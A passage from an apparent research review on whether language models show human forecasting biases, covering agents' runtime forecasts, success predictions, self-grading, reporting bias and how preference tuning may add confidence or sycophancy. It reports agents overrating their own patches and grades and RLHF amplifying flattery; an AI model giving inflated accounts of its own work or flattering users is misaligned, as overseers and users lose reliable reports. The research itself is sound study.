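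But stopping early probably explains only part of the bias. In another experiment, the agents were asked to work on each of the 222 tasks for different set times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Asking for the longest time improved the score on only about a quarter of the tasks and made no difference on nearly two thirds.

A forecaster can also look accurate by luck. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of the program-rebuilding tasks. Opus 4.8's predictions averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, while GPT-5.5's predictions averaged 72 minutes and its runs only 17.5. Both models gave much the same stock answer, and Opus 4.8's runs happened to take about that long. A stock answer overestimates quick tasks and underestimates slow ones, so the direction of the average error depends on which tasks are in the test.

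This doesn't explain the results for the three newer agents. Their forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual runtimes, so a task that took 10% longer got a forecast about 9% to 11% longer.

### Do models quote human durations?

A model has no clock and no information about how fast its hardware runs. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), generating 200 tokens (short pieces of text) of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a home computer. A model could have learned how long work takes mainly from text, and most of that text is about people. The overestimates might therefore reflect how long the work would take a person.

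Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug or summarizing a passage, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. They often predicted minutes for tasks that took a few seconds. The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of 4 to 7 times, applies only to these two models. The two small open models tended to underestimate, with median forecasts of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. Neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual durations.

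GPT-5 also seemed to judge how long a task would take by how difficult it sounded. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labeled as harder was actually quicker, so that anyone who relied on difficulty would fail. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of them.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested more directly whether models repeat human durations when estimating their own, using Sol and an earlier version of Fable. In 4,100 separate sessions, they asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates were about four times as long for the human as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the models clearly weren't just repeating human durations. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast version of the programming language Lua, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person, which is about two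 years of full-time work.

The models may still start their forecasts from human durations. On short tasks, neither model predicted it would be faster than a person, but on long ones they predicted being up to about ten times faster. All of Garikaparthi's single-step tasks were short, so GPT-5 and GPT-4o may well have given human times for them. On longer tasks, a model might start with the human time and reduce it too little. If a job takes a person an hour and the model 5 minutes, a forecast of 20 minutes is a third of the human time but still four times the model's actual time.

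Both models also expected to be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent". Weinstein's students similarly rated their own prospects above their classmates', but these two are leading models and may really be faster than a typical agent.

### Minutes and tokens

Models err in the opposite direction when they estimate the amount of text a task will take instead of the time. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five leading models to predict the total tokens they would use on two kinds of task, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban and questions that required searching for information. On both, all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated. Models that were weaker at a task were more likely to expect it to use few tokens.

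A model can underestimate its work and still overestimate the time, because a forecast in minutes also depends on speed:

expected time = expected tokens ÷ expected tokens per second

Suppose a model expects to write 10,000 tokens at 10 per second, which would take about 17 minutes. If it writes 20,000 tokens at 100 per second instead, it finishes in just over 3 minutes. Its time estimate was five times too long, even though the task needed twice as much text as it expected.

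An overestimate in minutes therefore doesn't show that a model overestimates the work itself. The token forecasts are a closer parallel to the human planning fallacy, since they don't depend on server speed. But a model in a new session can't be ignoring past overruns, because it has no memory of how many tokens its earlier tasks used.

### Do agents know whether they will succeed?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent running the same model estimated the probability of success before, during and after each attempt. Beforehand, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it reviewed the work at three points. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch, the set of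 changes the first agent had made.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After the work, the estimated chance of success was too high by 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Seeing the finished patch made little difference for GPT and Claude. In one case, a GPT reviewer had put the chance of success at 45% because the task depended on an exact setting that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

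Claude is the one exception, since three quarters of the way through an attempt, its average estimate was 10 points too low. Its estimates had fallen by 46 points on attempts that went on to succeed and by 38 on those that failed, so the low average didn't come from identifying which attempts were failing.

The students in Buehler and colleagues' study were too optimistic, but those who expected to take longer generally did. The agents were too optimistic and also poor at distinguishing successes from failures. Random guessing would give a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure half the time. GPT did so 62% of the time before the attempt and 58% afterward, while Claude did so 64% and 55% of the time. With only 100 tasks, most of these figures are hard to distinguish from guessing.

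### Is the error just a result of hard tasks?

Anyone who is unsure and answers 50% will look overconfident on tasks with a 25% success rate. This could account for 15 to 28 points of the errors in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, but their models gave estimates well above 50%. Easier tasks are a better test of overconfidence, because an unsure forecaster who stays near 50% will underestimate the success rate.

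*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success on two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The models were GLM-5.2, which is large, Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of task. The predictions below are approximate because we calculated them by adding the published gaps to the models' success rates.

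| Model | Easier set: predicted | Easier set: actual | Harder set: predicted | Harder set: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 solved well over half of the tasks in both sets but still overestimated how many it would solve, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. All three models predicted less success on the harder set, but their predictions dropped by less than their actual success rates did.

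The models' predictions also depended little on their own ability. Tmax-9B's success rate on the easier set was 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average prediction was about 3 points lower. On one task in the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26, though both had given themselves an 88% chance. The models may have been judging how feasible the task looked in general rather than for them. This explanation doesn't fit every task, since Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance on another and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

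Opus 5 appears to contradict the pattern, but its low grades for good work may reflect a habit of answering in the 70s and 80s more than modesty. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to grade their own work on the program-rebuilding tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and Sol overrated itself too. Opus 5 usually graded itself more than 10 points too low, but it scored so close to 100% that it had little room to overrate itself. On one program where Opus 5 and Sol both did badly, they guessed about 70%, and the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

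### Do models learn from their own record?

For these predictions, the base rate is how often the model solves tasks of the same kind. A model can't have learned this rate in pretraining, because its results didn't exist yet. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks might leave some trace of how often its attempts worked. In the experiments described so far, the agents mostly lacked this base rate, which is different from neglecting it.

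In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could learn from their past results. They first confirmed that every model they tested from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks. They then offered each model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Each accepted contract paid the model $1 if it solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each had an even chance of being one the model could solve. The model could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted. They repeated the sequence 512 times with different tasks.

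By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. GPT-4.1's predictions and the share of contracts it accepted hardly changed, so its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so bad decisions came mainly from those probabilities being too high.

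A prediction that hardly moves after a model sees its record, as with GPT-4.1, is much better evidence of neglect than one that merely stays above 50%, because eight results are too few to justify a drop all the way to 50%. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if it had already solved 8 tasks out of 10. If it then solves 4 of the next 8, its estimate should fall only to 67%, or 12 out of 18. For the estimate to fall only to 79%, the model would have to give its starting estimate as much weight as about 230 earlier tasks.

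Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning in the first two experiments, because a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its prediction. This left open whether reasoning would have helped the models use their record. In a third experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of longer programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the models that reasoned did no better than the others.

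All the Claude Sonnet models in that experiment became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident during Kaddour and colleagues' test. The results may differ because of the questions as well as the models. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second agent and told it to consider signs of confusion.

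### Optimism, overconfidence or neglect?

All these results count as overconfidence because the models expected more success than they achieved. Some of the excess may be overclaiming, since the researchers asked for the probability of success but didn't separately ask for the probability of failure. The highest Skew in OptimismBench was 16.6 points, or about 8 points of overclaiming per question. An error of that size would explain much of GLM-5.2's 13-point gap on the easier tasks, but only a small part of the 34- to 55-point gaps in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

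It is harder to tell whether the models were optimistic, because success was the desirable outcome in every test. They might have been just as confident of an undesirable outcome. One way to check would be to have a model assess the same patch twice, once after reading that its team benefits if the patch works and once after reading that its team benefits if the patch fails. An optimistic model would give a lower probability of success in the second case, while a model whose confidence comes only from how plausible the code looks would give the same probability in both.

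Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so its higher rating of its own work isn't necessarily favoritism. All four averages were too high, so the models may overrate code no matter who wrote it, which is a different error from people's optimism about their own tasks.

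These experiments also can't show that the models are more overconfident than people, because no people predicted their success on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models answered trivia questions and interpreted drawings. The models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right.

### Estimates of people's projects

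A user who asks how long a project will take usually wants to know how long it would take a person. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate how many minutes an expert would need for a task, given its description and example durations for easy and hard tasks. Both models put a set of cybersecurity competition puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. However, the recorded times are for the first solution in each competition, so an accurate estimate for a typical expert would also have been longer.

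On 500 software repairs, the same models' time estimates varied too little and barely differed between repairs that take an hour or two and longer ones. The comparison times were rough categories, such as "1 hour to 4 hours", that people had assigned to the repairs.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* compares Claude's estimates with the times developers recorded for software tasks. The estimates were informative but, again, too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports that the correlation between estimated and recorded times (both on a logarithmic scale) was 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 for the developers' own estimates.

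METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a higher correlation of 0.83 in its own test. A model read records of coding sessions and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates were typically within two to three times the staff's. But the staff's figures were also estimates, so any error they shared with the model wouldn't show up. The model could also see how the work had gone, which someone planning a task can't.

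Even a good forecaster will underestimate tasks that turn out to be long, so this pattern does not by itself show the planning fallacy. Suppose a group of tasks look identical in advance, and half turn out to take one hour and half three. The best estimate for each is two hours, which is too long for the quick tasks and too short for the slow ones. To detect a bias, researchers have to group tasks by estimated time instead, and check whether the tasks that a model said would take two hours took two hours on average.

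Most of these tasks also take hours or less, while costly overruns tend to happen on projects that last months and depend on many people. Malberg and colleagues did ask about business projects. In one version of their planning-fallacy test, a model chose what percentage of time to allocate to a project. In the other, it also read the percentage by which similar projects had overrun. They counted the model as biased if its answer in the second version wasn't sufficiently higher than in the first.

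The test doesn't use true durations, which Malberg and colleagues considered infeasible, so it measures only how a model responds to news of past overruns. Suppose a project needs 60% of the available time. One model allocates 60% in both versions because it already allowed for delays. Another allocates 20%, then raises its answer by half to 30% after reading that similar projects overran by half. The test would count the first model as biased and the second as unbiased, although the second allocates half the time the project needs.

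## Does pretraining import these biases from human text?

Pretraining affects which biases a finished model shows, but no published experiment appears to have traced base rate neglect or optimism bias to a model's training text. The main experiment on the origin of such biases, from July 2025, found no measurable optimism in its models and did not measure base rate neglect.

### Two routes from text to bias

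A model could learn a biased judgment by imitation. If 1,000 new restaurant owners overestimate their chance of lasting five years and write 90% in their business plans, a model trained to continue such plans will learn to write 90% too.

A second route requires no mistaken writers. Suppose 300 of those restaurants last five years and 700 close. Journalists write 14 articles about each survivor and 2 about each closure, and every article is accurate. The model then reads 4,200 articles about survivors and 1,400 about closures. If it takes the share of articles for the share of restaurants, it will put the chance of survival at 75% instead of 30%. In odds, the distortion is a single multiplication:

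odds in the text = true odds × coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is the number of articles per survivor divided by the number per closure, here 14 ÷ 2 = 7. Multiplying the true odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio gives 21 to 7, or 3 to 1.

This forecast looks optimistic although no writer was. If closures got more coverage than survivors, the forecast would look pessimistic instead.

The second route could explain why a model recalls a base rate badly, but not why it neglects one given in the prompt. The Jason prompts included the base rate, so GPT-4o's prior weight of 0.10 on the stereotyped description must have another cause.

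### How text differs from the world

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. People rarely mention what their readers already know, and they write more about what interests them.

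The distortion can be large for accidents. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That implies roughly 2,700 times as many mentions per plane crash as per motorcycle crash. The figure is only a rough guide, because the text wasn't limited to one country or year.

Some of the counts favor good outcomes. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. But "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", so a model that learned how often people are late from these phrases would predict too many delays, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy.

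Indirect evidence also suggests that common English words tend to be positive. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which score possible answers during preference tuning. When the prompt asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, only two clearly did. Positivity therefore seems to explain much of the pattern, as it would if common words tended to be positive. But a positive vocabulary doesn't necessarily lead to optimistic probabilities. Even if "won" appears more often than "lost" in its training text, a model can still assign a randomly chosen runner in a ten-person race a one-in-ten chance of winning.

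Early models picked up reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the models' scores for different actions with how often people do those things. The models exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. They amplified the distortion in the text, which is different from amplifying a human bias. Post-training didn't cause this, because the models were only pretrained.

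The test measured only which words the models predicted in a sentence, though. People write "killed" more often than "breathing", so a good predictor of text should predict it more often. The same model could still give the right answer when asked how often people are killed.

Text also contains clues that help correct the distortion. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Larger models seem to use such clues at least some of the time. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM and concluded that very large models can overcome some reporting bias about color. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had found that, on most measures, text was a worse guide to the colors of objects with one typical color than to the colors of objects with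 several, presumably because nobody needs to mention the obvious color.

People who depend on what others tell them face the same difficulty as language models trained on text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals reflect the incomplete information in sighted people's language. Mistaken beliefs about colors are easier to correct than mistaken beliefs about the survival rate of new restaurants, which few writers know.

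### The cross-tuning experiment

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether a model's biases depend more on its pretraining or on its instruction tuning. It uses two open models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, each with its own instruction data. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

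The researchers trained each pretrained model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new parameters, for a total of 12 models. If instruction data caused the biases, models trained on Flan should show similar biases whether they started as OLMo or T5. If pretraining caused them, the OLMo models should show similar biases whichever instruction dataset they were trained on.

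Itzhak and colleagues scored each model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios. They treated the 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups, mainly with the silhouette score. For each model, this is:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. An average near 1 means the two groups are tight and well separated, and an average near 0 means they are hardly separated. The second column of the table shows the results of the same analysis with 6,000 scores, one for each combination of bias and scenario.

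| How the models were grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By an algorithm that looked for two groups | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model worked better than grouping them by instruction data, and about as well as letting an algorithm search for groups. But even grouping by pretrained model separated them only weakly. With 32 scores, models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to one another than to the other group, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. With 6,000 scores, the grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant, so instruction tuning had a detectable effect.

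The last column shows a replication with six models that other groups had made from Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The pattern was the same, but six models are too few to establish it statistically. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so a split chosen at random would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best.

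### What did it find about optimism, planning and base rates?

We can infer little about base rate neglect or optimism bias from these overall patterns. The table gives the average score over three seeds for the most relevant tests, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Positive scores mean a human-like bias, and Itzhak and colleagues treat anything between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

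| Model and instruction data | Optimism | Planning fallacy | Illusion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.17) |
| OLMo with Flan | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.05) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.16) | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| T5 with Flan | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.40) |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

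All 12 optimism scores were indistinguishable from zero, so there was no optimism to trace to a source. Half of the planning scores fell outside the neutral range, four above it and two below. The planning scores varied so much between seeds that neither pretraining nor instruction data had a clear effect.

Malberg and colleagues found that random answers also average about zero, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. These models were fairly weak, answering only about half the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. The optimism and planning tests also have no true answers to compare the models' answers with.

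None of the 32 tests measures base rate neglect. The test called "conservatism" involves no probabilities; it checks whether the model sticks with the first option after reading three arguments for it and then three for another. The illusion-of-control test comes closest to measuring base rate neglect because it states a 50% success rate. On that test, OLMo models scored 0.11 higher on average than T5 models, and models trained on Flan scored 0.13 higher than those trained on Tulu-2. Instruction data therefore mattered about as much as pretraining, though with three seeds per combination both differences could be noise.

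### Does a shared origin mean the bias came from people?

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites the cross-tuning experiment to support the claim that models inherit biases because human language reflects cognitive errors. The experiment can't establish this because it didn't change the pretraining text or measure the errors in it.

The paper's method would even miss a bias that both models had copied equally, because its groups depend on differences between OLMo and T5. If human text had given both models an optimism score of 0.5, the optimism test would add nothing to the distance between the groups. Errors common to most human writing should be present in the training text of both models, so they may not separate the groups.

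Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. On valid arguments, OLMo's average bias score was −0.20 when tuned on Tulu-2 and −0.23 when tuned on Flan, while T5's was 0.08 and 0.10. Changing the instruction data made almost no difference, which is good evidence that something before instruction tuning affected the bias. But people's belief bias is positive, so OLMo's negative scores can't be a simple copy of it.

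T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and T5 learned to fill in missing passages while OLMo learned to predict the next token. Any of these differences could make models group by pretraining. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so the matching result from them is useful evidence despite the small sample.

The base models also showed little bias on the tests where Itzhak and colleagues published scores for them. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before any fine-tuning and −0.32 after its developers' original fine-tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a "latent bias" that fine-tuning brings out. That is possible, but the near-zero scores could also mean that the base models had no such bias or couldn't do the task.

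The experiment may also understate the effect of instruction tuning. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Google's fully trained Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias, or favoring members of one's own group, but the versions with reduced training averaged only 0.19. For status-quo bias, the scores were 0.86 and 0.19. Across all the biases, the average scores of the models with reduced training correlated only moderately with those of the originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and still grouped by pretraining, so the reduced training probably didn't create the pattern, though it may have exaggerated it.

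### Newer models, stage by stage

More recently, in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B, a newer relative of OLMo-7B, at every stage of training. They asked it for 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted it as biased when it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They called a bias deep if that answer also tended to return in 30 rewordings of the request, such as asking which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't.

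| Stage of training | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (final stage) | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

The total was 46.2% after preference tuning, which came between the last two stages. Most of the deep biases were already present after pretraining, while the shallow ones grew at every later stage. This may help explain why studies disagree about where biases come from, since the answer could depend on whether a test uses one wording or many. But a request for a random butterfly has no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to probabilities.

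*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user, changed models' answers. Base models almost never followed the cues. Post-training made a pattern of internal activity linked to following them three to five times stronger. Following a misleading cue is a different error from neglecting a base rate, but the result shows that post-training can bring out a bias that base models hardly display. Post-training can also remove a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that intuitive errors in older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

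Even a bias in a recent base model may not have come from people. According to the study of misleading cues, Alibaba used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A base model trained on such text could pick up habits that another model acquired in post-training.

Comparable evidence is missing for optimism and base rate neglect. Cho and Koshiyama also scored base models, but they used Skew, which measures overclaiming. The Jason test would work better, and researchers could run it on every stage of Olmo 3.

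### Distortions from next-word prediction

A model could also make human-like errors because of the task it was trained on, even if its training text contained no such errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. It also had trouble counting to 29, which is much rarer in text than 30.

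This is almost the reverse of base rate neglect. The model gives too much weight to how often an answer appears in text, which is a base rate but the wrong one. The same tendency could affect probability questions if models favor familiar figures. It may be why Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the taxi problem's famous 41% even when the problem added a second witness, which changed the correct answer.

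In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. The models broke such rules in much the same way as people do, although the larger ones did so less.

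Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. In this model, a judge imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs, and then adds β imaginary cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't. On average, the result is:

stated probability = (N × underlying probability + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 5% becomes 14%, and 95% becomes 86%. Suppose the judge's underlying probabilities are 30% for rain, 20% for cold without rain, and 50% for rain or cold. The stated probabilities are then 34%, 26%, and 50%, so the first two add up to 60%, 10 points more than the third.

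Pulling every estimate toward 50% can look like optimism bias or base rate neglect. It resembles optimism because it makes rare successes seem too likely, but it also makes rare disasters seem too likely. It can resemble base rate neglect by lowering the measured prior weight. If the right answers to two versions of the Jason question are 25% and 75%, this judge will give 30% and 70%. The ratio of the odds falls from 9 to 5.44, which corresponds to a prior weight of 0.77, even though the judge used the base rate correctly before shifting the estimates.

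However, a pull of this size can't account for GPT-4o's results. When the description contained nothing relevant, GPT-4o gave exactly 25% and 75%, with no pull. For the stereotyped computer scientist, it gave 74% with the lower base rate. Under the same assumptions, it should then have given about 88% with the higher base rate, but it gave 78%.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-word prediction causes the pull because a model has to average over the different probabilities an event might have. Their derivation uses assumptions that hold only approximately for language models, and a judge who answered 50% to every question would break the rules of probability in a similar way. Neither they nor McCoy and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, so neither group can rule out that post-training contributed.

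Researchers could test the three explanations on a base model with public training text, such as OLMo-7B. They would need events with known frequencies, counts of how often the text mentions each outcome, and the probabilities its writers give. If the model copies human judgments, its errors should track the writers' estimates. If it absorbs reporting bias, its errors should track how often the text mentions one outcome relative to the other. If prediction itself is the cause, the model's estimates should move toward 50% whatever the text contains.

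## Does preference tuning add optimism?

No published experiment appears to show that preference tuning makes a model's probabilities more optimistic. There is evidence for some of the steps by which it could, since reward models give higher scores to confident answers and training on users' ratings helped make one version of ChatGPT flattering. But the main before-and-after comparison, in OptimismBench, measures overclaiming rather than optimism in probabilities, and the effect of tuning on calibration varies between tests.

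### How preference tuning could shift a probability

Preference tuning starts with pairs of answers to the same request. A rater picks the better answer in each pair, which becomes the "chosen" answer, and the other becomes the "rejected" one. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that gives each answer a score, r, instead of writing text. Training minimizes this quantity, the preference loss:

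loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer. If both answers have the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same kind of comparison to the language model, without a separate reward model.

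Nothing in the formula checks whether an answer is true. Suppose raters compare two equally well-written reviews of a business plan, one giving it a 60% chance of success and the other 40%, and pick the more encouraging review 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the encouraging review scores log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving far from its starting behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

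new odds of the encouraging review = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β)

Suppose the model originally wrote each review half the time. With β = 1, it will write the encouraging one 60% of the time, as often as raters pick it. With β = 0.1, the odds of it writing the encouraging one become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the average stated chance of success rises from 50% to almost 60%. Training in practice may stop well short of this point, and raters care about accuracy too, but tuning can still make the model write encouraging reviews much more often than raters pick them.

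Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. They find that, to a first approximation, tuning increases agreement with the user if answers that agree get a higher average reward than answers that don't. By the same reasoning, tuning should add optimism if reward models score hopeful forecasts above equally accurate gloomy ones.

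### What do reward models favor?

Preference tuning would make a model more optimistic if it rewarded encouraging answers, but would push the model's probabilities toward 0% or 100% if it rewarded confident ones. For example, giving a plan a 95% chance of failing is confident but not encouraging.

The best evidence concerns confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers from a standard test of reward models. They then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. Both reward models they describe in detail consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer.

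This preference may not have come directly from raters. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the models may have generalized from assertive wording or acquired the preference in pretraining. Reward models can also favor things that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The superficial features it studied correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's.

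Researchers could also use Leng and colleagues' design to test reward models for optimism. They could attach "80% chance of success" or "30% chance of success" to the same review of a plan, then repeat the test with chances of failure. A reward model that favored high numbers in both cases would encourage overclaiming, while one that favored high chances of success and low chances of failure would encourage optimism.

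### Does tuning make models overconfident?

Leng and colleagues conclude that preference tuning makes models more overconfident. On one multiple-choice test, models' confidence scores varied widely before tuning and were mostly high afterward. But their main results, which measure calibration error, are mixed. To calculate this error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, counting overconfidence and underconfidence alike. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, standard preference tuning lowered the error in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B answering without written reasoning, it raised the error in 5 of 6, but by less than 2 percentage points each time.

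Calibration error can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. After preference tuning, Llama's accuracy on school math problems with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 98% before tuning and almost 100% afterward, so tuning had little room to raise it.

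Comparisons with base models show a larger change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after post-training. With confidence calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters, average calibration error rose by about 13 points after post-training, and using the chat format added almost 3 more.

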